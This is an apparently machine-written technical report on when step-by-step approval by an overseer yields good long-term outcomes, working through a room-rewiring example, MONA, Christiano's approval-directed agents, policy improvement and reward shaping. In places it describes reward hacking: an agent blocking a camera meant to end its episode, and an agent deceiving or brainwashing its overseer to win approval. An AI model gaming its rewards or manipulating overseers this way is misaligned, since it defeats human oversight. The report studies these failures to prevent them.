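# When Do Individually Approved Steps Add Up to Good Long-Term Outcomes?

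## The question, and what it means to approve a step

Many long tasks are supervised one step at a time. An agent (a person, an organisation or a computer program) proposes or takes an action, called a step, and an overseer judges it before the agent moves on to the next. The overseer's judgment, whether a score or a plain yes or no, is called approval. An agent optimises myopically if it chooses each step only for its own rating, ignoring those of later steps. The question is whether steps chosen this way add up to a course of action the overseer would have wanted as a whole. This is an old problem in decision theory and the mathematics of planning, and a more recent one in AI safety.

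Suppose a room needs new wiring and a coat of paint. If the household paints first, the fresh walls are worth +3 right away, but the later work adds only +4 because the electrician has to cut into the new paint. If the household opens the walls first, living with dust and holes for a while is worth −1, but the later work adds +10. Painting first totals 7, and opening the walls first totals 9. An overseer who understands the question as "which step leaves the room nicer tonight?" will approve painting, while one who understands it as "which step gets us the better room?" will approve opening the walls, even if both know the same facts and have the same taste in rooms.

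### What a rating can measure

A rating of the immediate result includes only what the step itself brings. In the room example, painting scores +3 and the alternative −1, so painting is rated higher.

A rating of progress measures a step's marginal gain, which is how much it adds, towards some goal, to what the agent has already done. Suppose the overseer has a list of four jobs (open the walls, lay the cable, replaster, paint) and counts each as a quarter of the project. On the first morning, painting and opening the walls both count as a quarter, so the overseer has no preference between them. The tie comes entirely from weighting the jobs equally. An overseer who weighted them by hours of labour would favour whichever takes longer, and the idea of progress doesn't determine which weighting is right.

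A forecast covers the immediate result and everything the overseer expects to follow from it. Here the ratings are 7 and 9, and opening the walls is rated higher. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this non-myopic approval, and trains AI agents on it myopically so that they have no incentive to learn undesired schemes that take several steps to work.

| What the overseer rates | Painting first | Opening the walls first | Verdict |
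|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate result | +3 | −1 | Paint |
| Progress on the four-job list | ¼ | ¼ | Tie |
| Forecast of the total | 7 | 9 | Open the walls |

A forecast can be a ranking instead of a number. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines approval so that only the order matters. If the human prefers one action to another in a given situation, the preferred action gets the higher rating. An overseer who doesn't know that the totals are 7 and 9 can still approve correctly by ranking the walls above the paint. This is much easier than estimating the totals, but the overseer still has to know what rewiring does to paint.

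### Picking the best step, or letting a step through

An agent can use approval to choose the available step the overseer rates highest, or the overseer can use it to allow any step whose rating reaches some threshold.

Gates are common in current AI products. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a three-tier scheme for software agents that act on a user's behalf. In the lowest tier, the agent proceeds and the system keeps a log. In the middle tier, the user sees a notice, such as one saying that the agent has saved a draft email, and has perhaps thirty seconds to cancel. In the top tier, which covers risky, irreversible or expensive actions, the agent stops until the user approves, rejects or changes the step. A scheme like this sorts steps by how much harm they could do, not by how much good they lead to. Knocking holes in the walls would plausibly fall in the top tier,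 while painting would not.

A gate that requires each step to have an immediate result of at least *c* guarantees only that the total over *T* steps is at least *T* times *c*. If *c* is zero in the room example, the household may paint and then rewire (+3, then +4), for a total of 7. The guarantee holds, but the household may never open the walls first, which is the better plan, with a total of 9. A gate on forecasts, set at 5, has a different flaw. It approves both first steps, so the household ends up with 7 or 9 depending on which one the agent happened to propose.

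Philosophers discuss a version of this problem with gates. *Instrumental Rationality and Proceeding Acceptably Over Time* examines Sergio Tenenbaum's view of a person who means to write a book and never does, although no single idle moment made the book impossible. Tenenbaum holds that the person was irrational over the whole period but not at any particular moment. The article accepts that a goal can be vague in this way, but disputes the inference that no moment was at fault. On either view, an overseer who checked only whether each idle afternoon ruled out the book would have approved them all.

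### The room in symbols

A state, *s*, is the situation the agent faces when it chooses. The room starts in state *s₀*, with bare walls and old wiring. An action, *a*, is something the agent can do there, in this case *paint* or *open*. The reward, *r(s, a)*, is the immediate worth of taking that action in that state:

r(s₀, paint) = 3 and r(s₀, open) = −1.

The horizon, *T*, is the number of steps over which outcomes count. In the room example, *T* = 2 if we count all the later work as one step. A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "finish the job from wherever it stands".

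The value of a state, V^π(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows the policy π. Under "finish the job", the painted room has value 4 and the opened room has value 10. (With a fixed horizon, value also depends on how many steps remain; in the room the state already makes that plain.) The action value, Q^π(s, a), is the total the agent can expect if it takes action *a* now and follows π afterwards:

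Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V^π(s′)],

where *s′* is the next state and E stands for the average over the states that might come next, weighted by their probabilities. So

Q^π(s₀, paint) = 3 + 4 = 7 and Q^π(s₀, open) = −1 + 10 = 9.

The forecasts depend heavily on π. Suppose the electrician comes back only with probability *p*, and otherwise leaves the household with holes and no further benefit. Opening the walls is then worth −1 + 10*p*, which exceeds 7 only when *p* is above 0.8. Two overseers who agree about the rooms can therefore disagree about the first step because they differ on how likely the electrician is to return. If the household will abandon the project after one day regardless, the forecasts return to 3 for painting and −1 for opening the walls, and the overseer should approve painting.

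The overseer's approval of action *a* in state *s* is *d(s, a)*. If approval measures the immediate result, *d* is *r*. If it measures progress, *d* is f(D ∪ {a}) − f(D), where *D* is the collection of steps already taken and *f* scores a collection against the goal. If it is a forecast, *d* is Q^π or any function that ranks the actions in the same order. Choosing the best-rated step means taking the action with the largest *d(s, a)*, while a gate allows any action with *d(s, a)* ≥ *c*.

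In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, researchers usually multiply a reward that arrives *k* steps later by γ^k, with γ between 0 and 1. Myopic optimisation is the case γ = 0. Uesato and colleagues point out that existing methods can therefore easily use approval, by treating it as the reward and setting γ to zero. Their theory assumes that the overseer knows the environment well enough for the best-rated steps to produce the best total. This simplification is reasonable for their purpose, which is to stop agents from tampering with the ratings, but it assumes that approved steps add up to good long-term outcomes, which is what this report examines.

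### Hugh, Arthur and the coherence claim

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), proposed in 2014 to build agents entirely around approval. His essay *Approval directed agents*, which appeared on Arbital, a website for technical explanations, describes a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not normally rate anything himself. In the simplest version, Arthur predicts how good Hugh would say the action is, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think.

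Christiano proposed this as an alternative to giving a machine a goal and letting it choose how to reach it. A powerful machine with a slightly wrong goal works against its owners and has an incentive to hide the mistake. He expected a slightly wrong description of Hugh's approval to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly too, and somebody notices. Nobody has to commit in advance to a theory of what is good, either, because Hugh can judge new situations as they arise.

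The drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them. In chess, he plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not actually be good. Christiano states this limitation more generally in his companion essay on act-based agents, also on Arbital, where he writes that such agents "only have as much foresight as the user". He thought Hugh could compensate for much of this limitation, because a hypothetical Hugh can have long hours, assistants and powerful computers, and can examine Arthur's decisions in much finer detail than a busy person would.

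In his essay on Arbital, Christiano tells Hugh to rate an action higher when he expects better consequences from it, so Hugh's approval is a forecast. But the ratings can still mislead Arthur if they show only whether an action is the best one. For example, suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggests that Hugh rate the action by what Arthur knew at the time, or let the ratings reflect how bad the outcomes are, or preferably both. If a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse gets 0, and a needless detour gets 0.995 because it is only slightly worse than a safe crossing, then the detour has a higher expected rating than the crossing's 0.99.

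The central claim appears in Christiano's essay as a reply to an objection. Arthur has to think to predict Hugh's ratings, and he might organise that thinking around a goal, which would bring the original danger back inside him. Christiano answers that Hugh's approval can govern the thinking too, so that Arthur runs a particular calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. Arthur's behaviour is then made up of very many small approved steps, and something has to ensure that they add up to good behaviour overall. Christiano argues that if Hugh is coherent, an agent that keeps taking the steps Hugh rates highly will behave, overall, in a way Hugh would approve of. By analogy, he says, steps that each maximise some quantity X lead to behaviour that maximises X.

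This coherence claim is the one to test, and the analogy does not establish it. Let X be the worth of the room. An agent that maximises X each evening paints first and ends with X at 7. To reach 9, each step has to maximise the eventual value of X, so the analogy works only if the ratings already reflect a forecast of that value. When the overseer forecasts accurately and assumes the right later steps, the claim is a theorem. Beyond that, the claim depends on what "coherent" means, and the essay never defines it. The term must at least exclude an overseer who prefers one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. It probably also requires Hugh's ratings on Tuesday to fit the plans behind his ratings on Monday.

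Christiano says that an agent built from parts that Hugh approves differs from an agent whose final actions Hugh approves. The composite agent may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to follow, which Christiano counts as an advantage. It may well be an advantage, but if Hugh can't follow the decisions, he can't check the agent's overall behaviour by looking at it, and the only reason to trust the agent is the coherence claim.

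*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) restates the proposal and tries to separate it from iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), Christiano's scheme for raising the abilities of overseer and agent together, which the post's author doubts would work well. An agent that wants a high rating at the end may deceive or brainwash the person who gives it. Following a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski, the post keeps the requirement that the person, as they are now, judge the plan before the agent carries it out, so that "brainwash the overseer" gets a low rating. The post compares this to someone who takes pride in honesty and would love an admired friend's praise, but will not trick the friend into giving it because they imagine the friend would be appalled by the plan.

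The same post lists two unsolved difficulties. First, a capable agent would weigh billions or trillions of plans, far more than people could inspect, so a learned model would have to judge them in the person's place, and its judgments may differ from the person's. Second, the person may be unable to judge a plan at all if it involves technology nobody has invented yet. The author does not claim to know whether the idea leads to a safe design.

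### What the overseer would want overall

To test the claim, we need a standard to compare the approved steps with. A trajectory, τ, is the whole sequence of states and actions. The overseer's preferences rank finished trajectories, and we can write this ranking as a score, *U*(τ). In the room example, *U* is the sum of the rewards, 7 or 9. *U* need not be a sum, since a household might refuse any plan that leaves holes in the walls over the winter, however well the room turns out. The coherence question is then for which kinds of approval, and which tasks, taking the step with the largest *d* at each point produces a trajectory at or near the top of the ranking by *U*.

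How the overseer arrives at *U* matters. A ranking with full information is the one they would give if they knew everything that happened, including that the electrician left a cable loose behind the plaster. A ranking on reflection is the one they would give after thinking for long enough. An online exchange headed *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates reflection with AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program. Its network suggests a move at once, but a long search through possible continuations may change the choice. At the limit of reflection, the rating of a move is the true probability of winning after playing it. The chess example makes reflection look simpler than it is, because the rules of chess define winning.

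Reflecting on a step is far easier for an overseer than reflecting on a whole future. In a later essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that people would have to become wiser and very different from what they are now to judge a future of billions of years, but they need only the information an AI system has to judge its action. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond. Long enough research would reveal which one, but the overseer only needs to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the system's evidence and the time it has to think, to guide the system's choice. This is a strong practical reason to rate steps, but it also means that the approvals come from a modestly informed overseer, while the ranking they are supposed to match may be that of an extremely well-informed one.

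More reflection is not always better. Christiano worried that if Hugh thought for a very long time, he might come to care less about the real world or decide that he was living in a simulation. Christiano preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions.

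## Approval as a forecast: when choosing the best-rated step is exactly right

Christiano's claim that approved steps add up to approved behaviour is a theorem if the overseer forecasts perfectly. Write V\*(s) for the largest expected total that any policy can reach from state *s*, and Q\*(s, a) for the expected total if the agent takes action *a* now and follows the best policy afterwards. Bellman's equation connects the two:

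V\*(s) = max over *a* of Q\*(s, a), where Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V\*(s′)].

The best total from here comes from taking the step whose immediate reward plus the best total achievable afterward is largest.

Now let the approval *d(s, a)* equal Q\*(s, a). Nothing follows the last step, so Q\* there is just the immediate reward and the best-rated action is the best one. One step earlier, an agent that takes the best-rated action gets its immediate reward and then the best possible total from the next state. Q\*(s, a) is the sum of the two, so the best-rated action makes that sum as large as possible. The same argument applies to every earlier step. An agent that only compares the ratings of its current actions therefore gets the highest expected total that any policy could.

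Farquhar and colleagues state this as Theorem C.3 in the appendix of the MONA paper. They split the agent's training signal into an immediate reward, r^I, and an approval, r^A, which covers only what comes after the step. The approval is ideal if it equals the expected optimal value of the next state, E[V\*(s′)]. In the room example, painting gets 3 + 4 = 7 and opening the walls gets −1 + 10 = 9. With ideal approval, r^I + r^A is the quantity that Bellman's equation maximises, so a myopic agent that maximises it at each step follows an optimal policy. The paper calls this an "existence proof". It shows that ratings that make myopic choice optimal exist for any task, but someone still has to produce those ratings.

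The proof holds even if the ranking of actions is partly wrong, as long as the top-rated action in every state the agent reaches is one of the best. It also requires the overseer to rank trajectories by the sum of their rewards, one for each step. If a household refuses any plan that leaves holes over the winter, its preferences meet this requirement only if the state records how long the holes have been there, so that the reward can depend on it.

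"Optimal" also means optimal for the reward in the task's definition, which may not be what the overseer wants. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world that Farquhar and colleagues use, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, which is meant to limit the agent to one box. But the agent can get both boxes in if it first blocks the camera with one of them. An overseer who perfectly forecast the highest achievable reward would approve of blocking the camera, and by Theorem C.3 the agent would do it. Farquhar and colleagues instead based the approval on the value of a policy that behaves as intended, and the myopic agent left the camera alone. In a later reproduction, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, agents with exact ratings behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Agents with the best learned approximation of the ratings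 did so 11.9% of the time, although they didn't block the camera either.

### Forecasting a fallible continuation

Few overseers know V\*. They may well know how they, or the agent, would carry on from a given point. Let π be that policy, with all its faults, and let the approval be the action value Q^π. Call the policy that always takes the best-rated action π′. Theorem C.4 in the MONA paper says that π′ does at least as well as π from every state. The proof starts with one line:

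V^π(s) = Q^π(s, π(s)) ≤ Q^π(s, π′(s)) = E[r(s, π′(s)) + V^π(s′)].

The inequality holds because π′ takes the best-rated action, and π's action was among the options. The right-hand side is the expected total from following π′ for one step and π for the rest. The same inequality holds at *s′*, so following π′ for one more step can't lower the expected total either. Repeating this until the horizon replaces π with π′ at every step without ever lowering the expected total.

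This is the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues call the result a "1-step" improvement over an expert, with perfect imitation of the expert being "0-step". In *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) draw the same conclusion about an agent that always picks the action with the best advantage over an expert, but warn that such an agent may still be far from optimal.

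One round of improvement can achieve nothing, which we can see by dividing the work on the room into smaller steps. Once the walls are open, the household can patch the holes and stop (+2) or lay the cable (−2). After laying the cable, it can replaster and paint (+12) or hang a sheet over the mess (0). The best plan is still worth −1 − 2 + 12 = 9, and painting first still leads to 7. Suppose the household habitually paints first, patches any hole it finds, and hangs sheets over anything worse. An overseer who forecasts these habits correctly gives the ratings in the first row below. In each later row, the overseer forecasts the policy that the agent adopted in the row above.

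| Round | Bare room: paint / open | Walls open: patch / lay cable | Cable laid: replaster / hang sheet | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 / 1 | 2 / −2 | 12 / 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 / 1 | 2 / 10 | 12 / 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 / 9 | 2 / 10 | 12 / 0 | 9 |

The first round corrects only the habit of hanging sheets, in a room the household never reaches. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) defines an improvement as a change that makes no state worse and, unless the policy is already optimal, makes at least one better, so this round still counts. A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies, and with exact forecasts the agent never returns to a policy it has improved on, so the rounds must end at an optimal policy. This procedure is called policy iteration. When the number of steps is fixed, good choices spread backwards from the end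 by at least one step per round, so a task of *T* steps needs at most *T* rounds.

All of this assumes that the overseer evaluates each new policy exactly. Forecast errors can cancel the improvement and can add up over a long task.

Searching several steps ahead is quicker than running several rounds. Sun and colleagues have the agent optimise over *k* steps and use the expert's values only for what comes after. With *k* = 3, the household finds the plan worth 9 in the first round, even with its bad habits. However, the agent now has a reason to take one step in order to set up another, which Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent by training it myopically.

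Looking further ahead can also lead to worse choices if no forecast covers the remaining steps. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the maximum, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards of +1, −10 and +100 on one path and 0, +9 and −100 on the other would produce this. The first path is ahead after one step, behind after two, and far ahead at the end. So an overseer who extends a forecast from today to next week may give worse advice if the consequences that matter arrive next month.

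### Whose continuation?

The proof of Theorem C.4 assumes that the agent can do whatever π would have done. This may be false if π is the overseer's own policy.

Suppose a mountain guide directs a novice by radio and rates each move by where the guide would end up after making it. The steep route leads to the main summit, worth 10, but it has an overhang that only the guide can climb. The gentle route leads to a lower summit, worth 6. The guide therefore rates the routes 10 and 6 and approves the steep one. The novice reaches the overhang and has to turn back, for a total of −5, even though every rating was an accurate forecast of the guide's own climb. Careful rating at the overhang doesn't help, because the novice can't make the move the guide would make there, and the best remaining option is to retreat.

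If the novice can climb the overhang with probability *q*, the steep route is worth 10*q* − 5(1 − *q*), or 15*q* − 5. This exceeds 6 only if *q* is above 11/15, about 0.73. A guide who wants the best result for the novice therefore has to estimate *q*, which is a fact about the novice rather than the mountain.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the overseer could predict how they would finish the task themselves, which they consider among the safest and most restrictive options. Alternatively, the overseer could predict how useful the action will be given that the agent will carry on, without observing what the agent does next. They expect this second forecast to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often evaluate a plan that they couldn't devise or carry out. They find the first too conservative, since it gives the agent no credit for plans the overseer couldn't complete.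 In the mountain example, the first forecast is instead too bold, because it overestimates the agent. I think overestimating the agent is the worse error, because it loses the guarantee that the agent will do at least as well as the policy in the forecast. An overseer who underestimates the agent misses opportunities but keeps that guarantee.

Forecasting the agent's own continuation is circular, because the agent's policy depends on the ratings and the ratings depend on the policy. The rounds in the table are one way to break the circle. If they settle, so that the overseer correctly forecasts an agent that already takes the best-rated step in every state, then V^π(s) equals the maximum of Q^π(s, a) in every state. This is Bellman's equation again, so the policy is optimal. The forecasts must be correct even in states the agent never visits. If the overseer keeps wrongly believing that the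 household would patch any open wall, the household keeps painting first, and nobody discovers the error.

Unequal abilities are still a problem if the agent copies the overseer. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person who stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can reproduce the person's failures almost exactly. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot that best mimics the person fails every time. The person wants the robot to succeed slowly, but never demonstrates this. An overseer who rates each action by what the robot can go on to achieve could easily approve the slower approach.

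The overseer could also have someone play out the rest of the task and rate the step by the result. But Farquhar and colleagues found that this can bring back multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns high ratings through an undesired strategy whose steps work only in combination.

### Constants and scale

Adding the same number to every rating in a state does not change which action a myopic agent chooses. If the overseer is in a good mood whenever the walls are open and adds 5 to every rating, patching goes from 2 to 7 and laying the cable from 10 to 15, so the agent still lays the cable. The overseer can therefore give advantages, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), instead of action values, because V^π(s) is the same for every action in the state. With a gate, however, a good mood can raise a bad step's rating above the threshold.

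The scale of the ratings can matter even when the agent knows all of them. In the MONA arrangement, the agent adds the approval to an immediate reward, so both have to be in the same units. If the overseer halves the approval for what follows, painting gets 3 + 2 = 5 and opening the walls gets −1 + 5 = 4, so the agent paints.

The scale of the ratings also matters when the agent is unsure what the overseer would say, which is why Arthur crossed the bridge in Christiano's example on Arbital. A case-by-case comparison of Hugh's two ways of rating shows where they differ.

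| Rating scheme and action | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action only: cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Best action only: detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| By outcome: cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| By outcome: detour | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Both schemes rank the actions correctly in each column, but the gaps between the ratings differ. If the bridge holds, crossing is better than the detour by only 0.005, and the best-action scheme stretches this gap to 1. If the bridge collapses, the detour is better by 0.995, and the scheme leaves this gap almost unchanged. The scheme therefore counts a trivial saving of time as much as a fatal fall. The saving is also 99 times as likely, so it outweighs the fall in Arthur's expected rating.

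Under the best-action scheme, Arthur crosses whenever the chance of collapse is below 50%, however short the detour. Under ratings by outcome, he crosses only when it is below 0.5%, which is the loss from the detour divided by the loss from a collapse. Multiplying one column by a constant can reverse his choice, but adding a constant to one column would still leave it unchanged, since that raises the expected ratings of both actions equally.

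If Hugh rates the actions by what Arthur knew, the ratings again only need to put the actions in the right order. Hugh would judge that somebody facing a 1% risk should take the detour, so he could rate the detour 1 and the crossing 0. But he would have to set aside what he knows about the bridge and work out what Arthur knew, which is a different skill from knowing about bridges.

### Potential-based shaping

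Constants do affect an agent that maximises the total of its ratings over the whole task. If every rating is 5 higher while the walls are open, the agent has a reason to open them and keep them open. Researchers have run into this repeatedly in reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a simulated bicycle that loses 1 per move, gets 100 at its goal, and gets an extra 3 for each move in the right direction. The bicycle gains 2 by moving forward and loses only 1 by moving back, so going round in circles forever scores higher than arriving. Klassen also quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, whose learning agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point for this reason.

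Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards are safe in their 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 1, the bicycle gains 3 for a move forward and loses 3 for a move back, so a full circle brings no extra reward. Over any trajectory the intermediate potentials cancel. If the final state has potential 0, what remains is −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent does. More generally, shaping lowers every action value in state *s* by exactly Φ(s), so the order of the actions stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: any extra reward that doesn't have this form can make the agent's best policy a bad one in some task.

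This guarantee covers agents that maximise the total. A myopic agent maximises only the immediate shaped reward, r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so its choice depends on the potential Φ. With Φ = 0, the household paints first. With Φ = V\*, the bare room has potential 9, the painted room 4 and the opened room 10. Painting then gets 3 + 4 − 9 = −2 and opening the walls gets −1 + 10 − 9 = 0, so the household opens the walls first. With this potential, the shaped reward equals the advantage under the best policy, which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Sun and colleagues describe the perfect potential as shortening the agent's planning horizon to a single step.

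Other potentials can also lead to the right choice in a particular task. If the opened room had potential 9 instead of 10, the household would still open the walls, which would score 8 against 7 for painting, before subtracting the potential of the bare room. But if fresh paint were worth 4.5 right away instead of 3, painting would score 8.5. Opening the walls would still be the best plan, with a score of 9 under the correct potential, but the faulty potential would lower that score to 8 and the household would paint.

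The same construction gives a counterexample to any potential that gets the difference in value between two states wrong. Suppose γ = 1 and Φ overstates how much better state *x* is than state *y*. Suppose also that the agent can step to either state, and that the step to *y* brings a larger immediate reward, by an amount above the true difference in value but below the difference in potential. Going to *y* is better, but the myopic agent goes to *x*. So a potential that makes one-step choice optimal for every possible set of choices can differ from V\* only by a constant, and that constant is 0 if the potential of the final state is fixed at 0.

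Ng, Harada and Russell could use much rougher potentials because their agents kept learning. In one of their grid worlds, each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. They estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, and agents with this potential learned substantially faster. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a learner with such a potential makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its estimate of the values. For a learner that takes later rewards into account, a potential is therefore a first guess that experience can correct. A myopic agent never makes that correction, so any error in the overseer's forecast keeps affecting its choices until the overseer changes the forecast.

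## How small errors in approval add up over many steps

An overseer's forecasts are rarely exact, so it matters how much a wrong rating lowers the total reward. We can calculate this with the performance difference lemma, which expresses the gap between two policies' total rewards as a sum over steps. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites Kakade and Langford (2002) as one of the first references to state the lemma.

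Let μ be the policy whose results the overseer forecasts and π the agent's own policy. At each step, compare the forecast before the step with the reward plus the forecast after it:

V^μ(s_t) − r_t − V^μ(s_{t+1}).

Now add these differences over the whole task. Each intermediate forecast appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, as the potentials did in reward shaping. The forecast after the last step is zero. What remains is V^μ(s₀) minus the rewards the agent collected. Averaging over everything that might happen when the agent follows π gives the lemma:

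V^μ(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E_π[ Σ_t ( V^μ(s_t) − Q^μ(s_t, a_t) ) ].

If μ is the best policy, each term is the value the agent loses at that step. In the room with the smaller steps, the best plan is worth 9. A household that opens the walls, lays the cable and then hangs a sheet over the mess loses 0, 0 and 12, so it ends with −3. A second household has the same bad habit of hanging sheets but paints first. It loses 2 on the first morning and nothing afterwards, because it never reaches a room with new cable, where the habit would do harm. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the lemma as a version of credit assignment, which means working out which step was responsible for which part of the result.

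### Ratings that are slightly wrong

Suppose every rating is within ε of the true action value Q\*. The best action may be rated ε too low and a worse one ε too high, so the worse action can get the highest rating if its true value is at most 2ε lower. By the lemma, an agent that always takes the highest-rated action loses at most 2εT over *T* steps.

In some tasks, the loss reaches this limit. Suppose an agent chooses at each step between an option worth 2 points and one worth nothing, and its choice doesn't affect later steps. An overseer who underrates the first option by 1 point and overrates the second by 1 point rates both at 1. If the agent always picks the worthless one when ratings are tied, after 100 steps it has 200 points fewer than it could have had.

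The same argument works when the overseer forecasts a fallible continuation μ. With exact forecasts, the agent would do at least as well as μ. With small errors, it does at most 2εT worse than μ. Because this bound grows with T, small errors over a long task can cancel all the gains from a round of improvement.

If later rewards are discounted by a factor γ, later losses shrink too, so losing 2ε at every step adds up to a total loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long the task lasts. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) slightly tightened an earlier bound of this kind by Bertsekas. The limit is 2γε/(1 − γ) for an agent that estimates the value of each state and picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimate for the next state. The online notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give this formula and describe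 it as probably loose. It is loose for most tasks, but no smaller limit holds for all of them, as the example of a dripping tap can show.

Suppose a household with a dripping tap can either call a plumber or wait each day. Calling fixes the tap with no loss, while waiting adds 1.98 points of annoyance. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per day, the fixed tap and the dripping tap both have a true value of 0, since the household can always call. Suppose the overseer is off by 1 point on each, valuing the dripping tap at +1 and the fixed one at −1. The overseer then scores calling at 0 − 0.99 = −0.99 and waiting at −1.98 + 0.99 = −0.99. If the household breaks this tie by waiting, it will wait every day, for a total discounted loss of 1.98/0.01 = 198 points.

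### Limits per step and limits on the total

Losses can build up even if the overseer rates every step exactly. Suppose the overseer approves any step that gives up at most 0.1% of the value still available. After 1,000 steps, the agent may have kept only 0.999^1000, or about 37%, of the original value. If the limit is instead 0.1% of the original value, 1,000 steps can lose all of it. How much of this allowance an agent uses depends on what it gains by using it. For example, a builder who saves money by using slightly cheaper fittings has a reason to use all of it.

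The overseer could instead keep a running total of the value lost at each step and refuse any step that would take the total above a budget *B*. By the lemma, the agent then loses at most *B* on average, however many steps the task has. The agent always has a permitted action, because the best available action adds nothing to the total. But the overseer may refuse a step identical to one they approved earlier. A budget of 10 also allows a single loss of 10, which a limit of 1 per step would have stopped, so an overseer who also wants to prevent large single losses needs both limits.

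The running total should include only losses that come from the agent's choices. If a storm damages a half-built roof, the forecast for the house falls even though the builder did nothing wrong. An overseer who refuses any step that leaves the forecast more than *B* below the original might have to refuse every step after the storm. Comparing each step with the best alternative at that moment avoids this problem.

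Rating errors still add up under a budget. If each rating can be off by up to ε, the true loss from a step can exceed the loss the overseer records by up to 2ε, so the total true loss over T steps can reach B + 2εT.

### Why accuracy on familiar states is not enough

The bound of 2εT requires accurate ratings in every state the agent reaches, even for actions nobody has tried there. Overseers usually test their accuracy on past work, which doesn't include those actions. If they overrate one unfamiliar action, the agent takes it and may reach a state where their other ratings are less accurate.

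Ross and Bagnell, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), studied an agent that imitates an expert but, in the states the expert visits, chooses differently with probability ε per step. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the agent's total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as εT², rather than the εT one might expect.

The lemma explains the square if we swap the two policies. We can then count the agent's departures in the expert's states, provided that we measure the loss from each one by how the agent itself would continue. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) uses the lemma in this form. There are about εT departures, and an agent that copes badly with the consequences can lose up to *T* from each, so the total loss can reach about εT².

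A hypothetical car has a 0.1% chance per step of leaving the road. It was trained only on the driving of an expert who stays on the road, so once it leaves, it never gets back, and it loses 1 point for each step it spends off the road. It loses 4.9 points on average over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the journey nearly quadruples the loss. If the car can return after one lost step, the average loss is only about 0.1 points over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

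Linear growth therefore depends on two conditions. The agent must rarely make mistakes in the states it actually reaches, which usually means that somebody has corrected it there, and a competent driver must be able to recover from any one mistake with little loss. If a mistake would make such a driver lose at most *u*, the agent loses at most *u*εT. If the car has gone over a cliff, *u* can be close to *T*, and the loss can again grow with the square of *T*, however good the instruction was.

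Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that an agent learning from recordings can avoid a shortfall that grows with the square of the task's length. They measured error over whole trajectories and asked how many recordings the agent needs. When a deterministic expert follows one rule throughout, a longer recording contains more examples of that rule, so the error per step can fall as tasks get longer. With a suitable training loss, the agent's shortfall then grows at most in proportion to the range of possible total rewards. That range is *T* if each step can earn 1 point, and it stays constant if the task awards a single point at the end. Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds, but it assumes a fixed error per step.

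An overseer who rates each step as it comes up at least sees the states the agent reaches. A model that learns to predict approval from records of earlier tasks is in a position more like the car's, especially if those records contain few mistakes and few recoveries.

### Failures that multiply

If each step has a 99% chance of success and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. This is a special case of the lemma's sum. If success is worth 1 point, a failed step loses the whole point, and the agent can fail at a step only if all earlier steps succeeded. Adding up the chances of first failing at step 1, step 2 and so on gives an expected loss of about 0.63 points, which matches the 63% chance of failure.

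An overseer whose ratings were always within 0.01 of the truth would never approve a certainly fatal step over a safe one. Failures like these happen when ratings are usually right but occasionally very wrong, so we can learn little about them from the average error.

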